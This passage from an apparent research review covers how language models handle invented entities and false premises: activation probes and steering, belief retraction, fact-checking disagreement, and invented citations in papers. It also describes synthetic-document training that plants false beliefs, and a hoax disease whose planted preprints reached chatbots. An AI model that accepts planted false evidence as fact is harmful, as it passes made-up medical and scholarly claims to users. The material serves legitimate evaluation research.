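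The agents in Yu and colleagues' groups had a similar excuse for accepting the plausible claims, because every article that mentioned an invented product supported its existence and nothing on their web contradicted this. They had no such excuse for accepting the impossible claims. The excuse also weakens as the number of articles grows, because the later ones came from the promoter or from agents that had believed it. Ten articles that all derive from one source are little better evidence than one article, and an agent that treats them as ten separate confirmations will become more certain without having learned anything. A test could measure this directly by keeping the original source fixed, varying how many times others repeat it, and telling the agents where each article came from.

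The agents that dropped a false claim after a message from the platform did not necessarily show good judgement either. They may have weighed the message against what they had read, or they may have believed the most recent authoritative message, just as they had believed the articles. Sending the same kind of message against true claims would help distinguish these explanations, because a model with good judgement would give up false claims more often than true ones.

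How a message attributes its evidence also matters. If a user writes that the WHO has endorsed a claim about 5G and DNA, the message shows only that the user wrote it. A good reply would explain that such an endorsement would be important if it existed, that the model can't confirm it, and that the claim conflicts with what is known. Qi and Lerman's seven-point scale has no option for this answer, and a model that chose "neutral" to express it would be counted as having moved towards the falsehood. Scorers can avoid this problem by recording the model's response to the claim separately from its response to the source, as they would for an invented name.

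## What measurements inside the model add

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, asked Meta's Llama 3 8B for the early signs of Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder, a condition that doesn't exist. The model listed headaches, facial pain, and numbness or tingling in the arms or legs. A scorer can see that this is a confabulation but can't tell from the answer how it came about. The model may have processed the name like the name of a real disease, or it may have registered the name as unfamiliar and answered anyway. Better recognition of invented names would help only in the first case. To distinguish the two cases, researchers measure what happens inside the model before it answers.

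### How a probe works

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, each list has 2,048 numbers.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes such a list as input. To build one, researchers give the model questions with known labels, such as questions about real and invented places. They usually record the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. They then look for the weighted sum of the activations that best separates the two labels. With thousands of activations and only a hundred questions, some weighted sum will almost always separate the questions used to build the probe, so the probe can only be judged by its accuracy on questions left out of training.

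Good accuracy shows that the activations contain the distinction, but the model may not use it when it answers. Researchers test whether it does by steering. They take the difference between the two groups of activations as a direction, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is answering. If the answers change in the expected way, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, the direction has some influence on the model's behaviour.

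### Detecting invented names without refusing them

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real ones. From the fifth of the model's 26 layers onwards, a probe perfectly separated the two groups on questions it had not been trained on (AUROC 1.000). The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

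Unusual spelling may explain much of the perfect score, because the names in this set sound invented. The size of a name's input vector, which the model looks up before its first layer, was enough on its own to classify 83% of the names. Galeone and colleagues reply that one component of the model also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly (0.993). That makes spelling a less likely explanation, but it suggests that the signal reflects how familiar a name is to the model. If so, an obscure real place might produce much the same signal as an invented one.

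Using the signal to control the model gave mixed results. Steering along the activation direction that separated invented from real names made the model refuse less and fabricate more. A second direction, taken from the model's output vocabulary, contrasted cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The". It detected invented names equally well, and steering along it cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40% without causing refusals on 50 real questions.

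Galeone and colleagues then tilted this second direction by 15 degrees towards one built from refusal words, such as "cannot". They tested the tilted direction on a harder set of 115 questions.

| Questions | Number | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names | 30 | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Plausible inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora | 30 | 13% refused | 60% refused |
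| Easy real facts | 25 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure real facts | 20 | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real names that sound invented, such as Vanuatu | 10 | 60% correct | 60% correct |

Refusals of plausible inventions rose from 4 in 30 to 18 in 30, a clear effect even in a small sample. How much the tilt contributed is less clear, because the harder set included no test of the untilted direction. The real questions also need checking, since one asks for the capital of Nauru, which has no official capital, and declining to name one could be correct.

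Detection may have had little influence on the answers because its signal is a small part of the activations. Near the end of the network, the model's top prediction after the Norlandia question was "Nor", the start of the name, at about 99%. The rest of the activation, mostly a tendency to copy the name, was typically about 12 times as large as the detection signal, and removing that signal barely changed the prediction. But copying dominates at least as strongly for real names. Its dominance helps explain why the detection signal is weak, but not why some models refuse to describe invented things and others describe them.

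The angle between directions doesn't explain that either. In four models from three families, the detection and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, at 78 to 83 degrees apart. Yet one of the four, Llama 3.2 1B, refused every invented item. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle can't predict whether a behaviour will respond to steering.

### Other attempts at control

Ardoin and colleagues had more success with Llama 3 8B. They wrote 1,510 prompts in eight categories, including proteins, airports, celebrities and legal questions, and each category mixed known and invented entities. Steering the model along a direction taken from the celebrity prompts reduced confabulation in the other categories, and moderate steering left answers about known entities largely intact. Very strong steering made the model fail on real entities and could make its text incoherent. So a direction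 that detects invented names can also control the answer in some models, depending on how researchers construct it.

The same method could do harm elsewhere. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, an internal feature matched ordinary probes at detection, but changing it had no effect on refusals. Switching off 200 features together caused damage that a tester counting only refusals would have missed. Wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to none.

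Steering can also change little beyond the opening words of an answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. At a moderate strength, 97% of the replies began with a typical refusal opening, such as "As of", but only 30% went on to refuse, and the rest continued with an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its activations, led to about the same share of refusals. Steering in the opposite direction turned most of its refusals into wrong answers, which suggests that refusal had not been suppressing correct answers.

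### New inventions and familiar fiction

Familiar fiction can help to separate truth from familiarity, since a model has met Harry Potter many times although he doesn't exist.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) sorted statements into true, false and neither. The "neither" group contained both familiar fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and new inventions ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). The team tested 21 open models on statements about cities, medical treatments and word definitions.

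Dies and colleagues measured how stable a model's beliefs were by asking it twice whether each of a set of true statements was true, false or neither. The second time, they placed 100 of the "neither" statements before the question. A retraction is a "true" answer that the model gave the first time but not the second. The table gives the median share of initial "true" answers that models retracted.

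| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| New inventions with letter patterns like those of real statements | 51% | 49% |
| New inventions with letter patterns like those of fiction | 53% | 67% |
| Familiar fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Familiar fiction, only what is true within the story | 17% | 29% |

Newly invented statements disrupted the models more than fictional ones did, though the difference was smaller for medical statements. Because the letter patterns were matched, odd spelling is a less likely cause. Dies and colleagues also estimated each statement's familiarity from how strongly the models predicted its words. True statements were the most familiar, followed by false statements, fictional ones and new inventions.

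Retracting half the true statements doesn't necessarily mean that the models lost the underlying beliefs. A model that has just read 100 lines about Norminsk and Jamoates might infer that the next line is nonsense too, and answer "neither". Dies and colleagues counted that answer as a retraction and measured only true statements, so their result doesn't show whether the models became worse at telling true statements from others or more cautious about calling any statement true.

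Retractions were much rarer in the internal version of the test. Dies and colleagues retrained a probe with one group of "neither" statements labelled as true, then checked whether it still classified true statements as true. The retraction rate was less than 2% for city statements, 4% for medical ones and 8% for definitions. The two versions measure different things. Retraining a probe doesn't alter the model's activations, and the probe's training data still included true statements labelled as true, so a low rate was likely from the start. The result shows that the probe can classify invented statements as true and still classify most true ones correctly, but it doesn't show that the model would keep its beliefs during a misleading conversation.

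Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, applied the same three-way split to entities, using real ones (such as penicillin), fictional ones (the Millennium Falcon) and made-up ones (the drug tavoxidine). They gave models sentences to complete, such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and measured the probability of "real". They also trained probes on unrelated true and false statements and applied them to statements that each entity exists.

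In the sentence test, an unmodified Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, from *Blade Runner*, 3%, so it evidently did not treat everything familiar as real. Real entities scored 87 percentage points higher than made-up ones on average. The gap was only about 30 points with the truth probe, which averaged 76% for real entities and 45% for made-up ones. Asking the model therefore distinguished real from made-up entities better here than probing its internal state did.

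Nutter and colleagues studied the effect of training a finished model on synthetic documents that describe a false version of the world. After this training, Qwen3-14B also began to treat made-up entities that the documents never mentioned as real. The 87-point gap in the sentence test shrank to 31, and the probability the model gave to Harry Potter being real rose to 55%. The probe's gap also shrank, to about 10 points, but mainly because its scores for real entities fell. Training an earlier version of the model on the documents, and then adding the resulting changes to the finished model, kept the gap in the sentence test at about 70 points. A score on the fabricated tier can therefore change after training on an unrelated subject, so testers should measure it again after any further training.

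### Whether a probe reads truth, familiarity or wording

The main objection to probes is that they may reach high accuracy by detecting something other than the property they are named after. The four statements below show how a truth probe could score well by detecting familiarity.

| | True of the real world | Not true of the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Paris is in France. | Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. |
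| Unfamiliar | Dededo is in Guam. | Norminsk is in Jamoates. |

A probe that detects familiarity separates the rows, while one that detects truth separates the columns. Both would get perfect scores on a set containing only statements like the first and last. Galeone and colleagues' main set is close to this design. Their obscure and common real entities both belong in the left-hand column, so the almost perfect separation between them is evidence of a familiarity signal. Comparing obscure real names with plausible invented ones is a harder test, and it would show whether the activations also indicate that an entity exists.

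Ardoin and colleagues tested whether their detector responds only to whether a name is known. They kept the same names but changed the task to giving the last letter of a celebrity's name or saying whether it rhymed with "morning". Detectors trained on these prompts scored 50% and 48% on the original knowledge questions, which is about chance. Detectors trained on requests for facts about the same people scored between 90% and 94%. Ardoin and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects the model's reaction to a request for knowledge, not just whether the name is known.

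The detectors first compressed each activation from 4,096 numbers to two, which weakens the control. The compression doesn't use the labels, so it can discard the difference between known and unknown names whenever something else varies more. A detector trained on the medical questions, which do require knowledge, also scored only 51% on the other categories. In Falcon-Mamba, a model with a different architecture, the score of a detector trained on medical questions rose from 53% to 89% when Ardoin and colleagues skipped the compression. The near-chance scores on letters and rhymes therefore don't prove that the activations lacked a familiarity signal.

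The detectors also learned to tell real names from invented ones, not to tell whether the model confabulated about them. In one of the published examples, Llama 3 correctly said that there was no evidence of a film called *Echoes of a Silent Moon*. Some of the invented words are also doubtful. The model gave "abdomen" as a synonym for the fake French word "périton", but it may have read the word as a misspelling of *péritoine*, the lining of the abdomen.

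A probe's reliance on wording is easier to rule out than its reliance on familiarity. Kazei compared each probe with classifiers that saw the question's text and category but none of the activations, and counted only the probe's advantage over the best classifier. The test, ConfabQA, has 784 questions about real facts, some well known, some obscure, and some about events after the models' training data ended. Classifiers using only the text identified the questions about recent events about 95% of the time, mostly because those questions mention a year. A probe that reached 98% on that task would therefore add only about 3 points.

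Kazei also trained probes to predict whether a model was about to refuse or give a wrong answer. These beat the text-based classifiers by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. Predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct was much harder. The probe beat the text-based classifier by 2.4 points over all the questions but did 2.5 points worse on the obscure ones. A probe on the activations can therefore predict that a model will refuse without being able to predict whether its answer will be right.

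That conclusion doesn't hold for every model. On PopQA and TriviaQA, two public sets of factual questions, the probe's advantage in predicting correct answers was 24.9 and 21.3 points for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did about as well as the smaller one on PopQA, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. Kazei suspects it comes from a stage of Llama's training that teaches the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer wrongly.

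ConfabQA's labels are imperfect. Qwen3-1.7B graded the answers, and nobody had verified the reference answers for 400 of the questions about recent events. When a different model with web search regraded everything, the probes still outperformed a classifier based on the question's words.

The controls suggest that probes in some models detect more than the wording of the question, and that much of what they detect about invented names is probably familiarity. This signal is still useful for items with an invented referent, because an unfamiliar name is a reason for the model to abstain. It helps little with false claims about real things. Every word in "Chlorine makes drinking water radioactive" is familiar, so rejecting the claim requires knowledge about chlorine.

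### Using probes with a tiered test

A tiered set for probing needs items in all four cells of the table above. The obscure consensus claims included to guard against over-caution can fill the unfamiliar but true cell. Familiar fiction should form a separate group, since a model that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific may be describing the cartoon. Counting that answer as a false acceptance would overstate confabulation. Researchers should train the probe on some topics and test it on others, and report its accuracy alongside that of a classifier that sees only the text.

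The retractions in Dies and colleagues' experiment are another reason to put each claim in a separate conversation. Invented items may lower acceptance of consensus items that come later in the same conversation, and the false rejection rate would then partly measure question order. Shorter lists of 20 or 50 statements produced broadly similar results, so a small test could have the same problem.

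Probe results belong beside the answer scores, to help diagnose failures. Suppose a model accepts 30 of 100 invented names as real. If a well-controlled probe classifies 25 of those as unfamiliar, the model's internal state usually contains the information needed to reject the name, and training the model to use that information in its answers may help more than teaching it additional facts. Those 25 should still count as failures, because users received made-up answers. Outside testers can run this analysis only on models whose developers release the weights, and most of the probing experiments described here used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

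None of these studies includes a tier of contested claims. Dies and colleagues say their method could be extended to disputed claims, and the other test sets contain real, fictional or invented items, or factual questions with one reference answer. A probe trained on true and false statements would give a contested claim a score, but a middling score, like middling stated confidence, could reflect either a dispute or a gap in the model's knowledge. Distinguishing the two would require a probe trained to separate contested claims from equally obscure settled ones and tested on subjects absent from its training data.

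## Evidence from users' questions and published papers

Researchers wrote or selected most of the claims in the tests described so far. People using a language model ask about other things in their own words, and some may never mention anything invented, so a model's false acceptance rate on a test doesn't show how often it will mislead them. Claims that people submitted for fact-checking and the reference lists of scientific papers give some evidence about ordinary use.

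### Claims that users wanted checked

Lenz Research took 1,000 claims that users had submitted to the Lenz fact-checking platform, all from May 2026 or later. Five models with web search judged each claim: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. They had to choose one of five verdicts, from True through Mixed to False, with no option to abstain. The results cover the 997 claims on which every model gave a usable verdict.

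| Widest gap between any two verdicts | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| None: all five models agreed | 37% |
| One category, such as True and Mostly True | 40% |
| Two or three categories | 20% |
| Four categories: True and False | 3% |

The models disagreed on 63% of the claims. Their verdicts differed by only one category on most of these, but by at least two categories on 23% of all the claims.

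The models disagreed most in the middle of the scale. When at least three models chose True or False, all five did so about half the time. When at least three chose one of the middle verdicts, all five agreed in only 5% to 11% of cases. The scale probably causes part of this difference, because a middle verdict has a neighbour on each side and True has only one. Gemini chose True or False for about 83% of the claims and Sonar for about 43%, so two models could interpret a claim the same way and still label it differently.

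Lenz Research argues that at least one model must be wrong whenever they disagree, because only one verdict can be the best. That holds only if each claim has a single correct label. The models' verdicts on "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world" ranged from True to False, and the answer depends partly on whether "illegal" means abolished in law or punishable as a crime. Nobody labelled the claims by hand, so the study can't show which verdicts were wrong. Agreement doesn't show that the models were right either, since all five could have relied on the same mistaken web page.

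The models' disagreements are not good evidence of disputes among experts either. The claims with the widest splits include one about the price of a course of sessions at Auckland clinics and one about whether a lossless copy of a little-known album exists. Missing or hard-to-find records explain these splits better than disagreement among experts does. Some of the splits may also be random, because each model judged each claim only once and might have given a different verdict on a second attempt. Lenz, as a fact-checking platform, also benefits if people distrust a single model's verdict. It has published the claims and verdicts, so others can at least check the counts.

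The confidence ratings may be more useful for building a test. Verdicts were two or more categories apart 3% of the time on the 451 claims where every model rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10, and 54% of the time where at least one model gave 6 or less. A low rating from any of several models could therefore help a test builder choose which claims to send to specialists as candidates for the contested tier. A high rating from one model is much less informative, because 76% of all the answers had a confidence of 9 or 10.

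The study also suggests that a test with three tiers would leave out some kinds of claim. Most of the models chose a middle verdict for 235 of the claims, and no verdict won a majority for another 112. Together these are about a third of the set. Many may be partly true or overstated, like Qi and Lerman's claim about vitamin C, so a model could do well on all three tiers and still handle them badly. The proportion may be different in ordinary conversations, because people choose which claims to send to a fact-checker. Lenz also reworded the claims to remove emotional and ambiguous language, so the models were not tested on users' original wording.

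### References to papers that don't exist

A reference to a scientific paper is easier to check than most claims, because a paper with that title either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers.

Their program extracted the title from each reference and looked it up in an index built from two scholarly catalogues. This matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works, leaving 2.33% unmatched. Extracting the titles a second time cut this to 1.54%, and the team searched Google Scholar for the rest.

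Some real references still had no match because of formatting faults or gaps in the catalogues, so Zhao and colleagues didn't classify any individual reference as invented. The share of references without a match had been fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and they treated any later rise above that level as the share that language models had made up.

| Collection | Contents | Estimated share of invented references, August 2025 |
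|---|---|---|
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% |
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed biomedical papers | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% |

The rates rose most steeply from mid-2024, with no sign of levelling off. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, although the figure for the last four months is a projection. The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, and papers in which at least half the references had no match became only slightly more common.

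The timing suggests that language models caused much of the rise, and two other findings support this. Papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI-assisted writing had more invented references, and arXiv subfields with more such writing had higher rates (correlation 0.441). Inexperience alone can't explain why the rate began to climb when it did, because inexperienced authors were also writing papers before 2023. But it could contribute to both patterns, since authors who cited non-existent papers had published much less than their peers before 2023.

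The true rates are probably higher, because the method missed real papers that authors cited for claims the papers don't make. It also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it consistently, so an invented reference could pass once enough authors had copied it.

These rates are far below those from experiments. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which 19.9% to 91.4% of the references that chatbots gave researchers between 2023 and 2025 were made up. Both sets of figures can be right, because authors find most references themselves and may check the ones a model suggests. If a model invents 20% of the references it supplies, a rate of 0.39% in published papers could mean that authors took 2% of their references from the model and checked none of them, or that they took 10% and caught about four in five of the invented ones. Published papers alone can't show which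 is closer to the truth, so they can't show how often the model invents references.

Moderators and journals caught few of the invented references that authors had missed. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in manuscripts submitted to arXiv passed its moderators. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with the versions later published in journals, and 85.3% of the invented references remained.

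The fabricated tier differs slightly, because it tests how a model responds to an item that someone else invented. A model that questions a non-existent paper in a user's message might still make one up when asked for sources. A test could cover both behaviors by also asking for references to support some of its consensus claims, then searching for each title to check that it exists. In the study, when the author of an invented reference matched a real researcher, that person had published 68.8% more than researchers named in comparable real references. Crediting an invented paper to a prominent scientist would therefore make it more like the fabrications readers are likely to encounter.

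### A disease that researchers made up

A fabricated claim can appear to have evidence behind it once someone publishes it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up "bixonimania", a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly discolours the eyelids. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team posted two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024.

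The team made the hoax easy to spot. One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and credits its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. It gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, roughly the range from green to red. It also cites two papers about bixonimania from 2023, before the team had released anything about the disease.

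By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light. Some of the chatbots' answers could be ordinary confabulation, because the user's question already contained the invented name. Answers that named bixonimania when the user had given only symptoms are stronger evidence that the planted texts had reached the chatbots, because a model would be very unlikely to invent the same name by chance.

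In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes such a conversation. The chatbot first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and named bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses. The case shows that planted texts can influence a chatbot's answers, but neither article reports how many questions the team asked or how often the chatbots accepted the disease. The team also didn't compare bixonimania with an invented disease that nobody had written about, and it is unclear whether the chatbots learned the name in training or found it through a web search.

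Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) also took bixonimania to be real. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, they described it as an emerging form of periorbital melanosis and cited the preprint. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted their paper in March 2026. The preprint, posted under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), stayed online for nearly two years until its server withdrew it on 10 April 2026.

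Osmanovic Thunström says that the citation in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots treat the disease as more real. She gives no before-and-after figures, but her claim is plausible because Wan and colleagues found that well-made false evidence raises models' belief. Zhao and colleagues' method would probably have counted the citation as valid, because a search could find the preprint's title.

A chatbot that repeats a journal article is failing to judge its source, not inventing the disease. That failure is serious here because the preprint itself states that its participants were made up. Before the team published anything, a model should have replied that it had no record of bixonimania. Now it should explain that the disease is a hoax, unless it lacks web search and finished training before 2024, in which case "I have no record of this" is still correct.

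### From test scores to errors in use

Testers who invent a term know from the start that it is fabricated, and they can include as many invented items as they need for a precise result. But they also decide how often such items appear, so the test can't show how often users encounter them. Users' questions and published papers can show that, provided someone establishes which claims are false. Zhao and colleagues could do this at scale only because they limited their checks to titles.

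Multiplying a test result by a frequency from real use gives an estimate of how often users will receive a bad answer:

acceptances per 1,000 questions = questions per 1,000 with an invented premise × false acceptance rate

Suppose a model has a false acceptance rate of 5% and rejects 5% of real premises. For simplicity, assume every question either rests on an invented premise or concerns something real and settled.

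| Invented premises per 1,000 questions | Inventions accepted | Real premises rejected | Share of all rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | About 50 | About 2% |
| 100 | 5 | 45 | About 68% |

The same model accepts a fabricated claim once in 20,000 questions in the first setting and once in 200 in the second. When fabricated claims are rare, nearly all of the model's errors come from being too cautious, and few of its warnings are justified.

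The frequency of invented premises can also change which model is better. A second model might accept 40% of inventions but reject only 1% of real premises. With one invented premise per 1,000 questions, it makes about 10 errors, while the first model makes 50. With 100 invented premises per 1,000 questions, the second model makes 49 errors and the first makes 50, but 40 of the second model's errors are accepted inventions. If accepting an invented drug does more harm than doubting a real one, the first model is safer in this case.

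Based on the citation study, someone who asked a model about references picked at random from recent SSRN preprints would ask about roughly 19 invented papers per 1,000 questions, compared with about 2 for bioRxiv. At a false acceptance rate of 5%, the model would treat an invented paper as real about once per 1,000 questions for SSRN and about once per 10,000 for bioRxiv.

These estimates assume that the 5% measured on the test also applies to users' questions, which may not be true if users misremember real names or press the model to agree. Checking this would require testing the same models on both constructed items and real questions that specialists had labelled. Lenz Research tested known models but had no labels, while Zhao and colleagues could check the references but didn't know which model, if any, had produced each one.

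Such a study requires a lot of reading when invented premises are rare. If one question in 1,000 has an invented premise, specialists would have to read about 100,000 questions to find 100 of them. It takes less work to collect questions that users have asked, confirm that the names in them are real, and replace the names in a random half with similar invented ones. The items then have a known status and realistic wording. A separate random sample of unaltered questions can be used to estimate how often users' questions contain invented premises. If specialists found 10 in 10,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000, which is precise enough to tell a setting where invented premises are rare from one where they are common.
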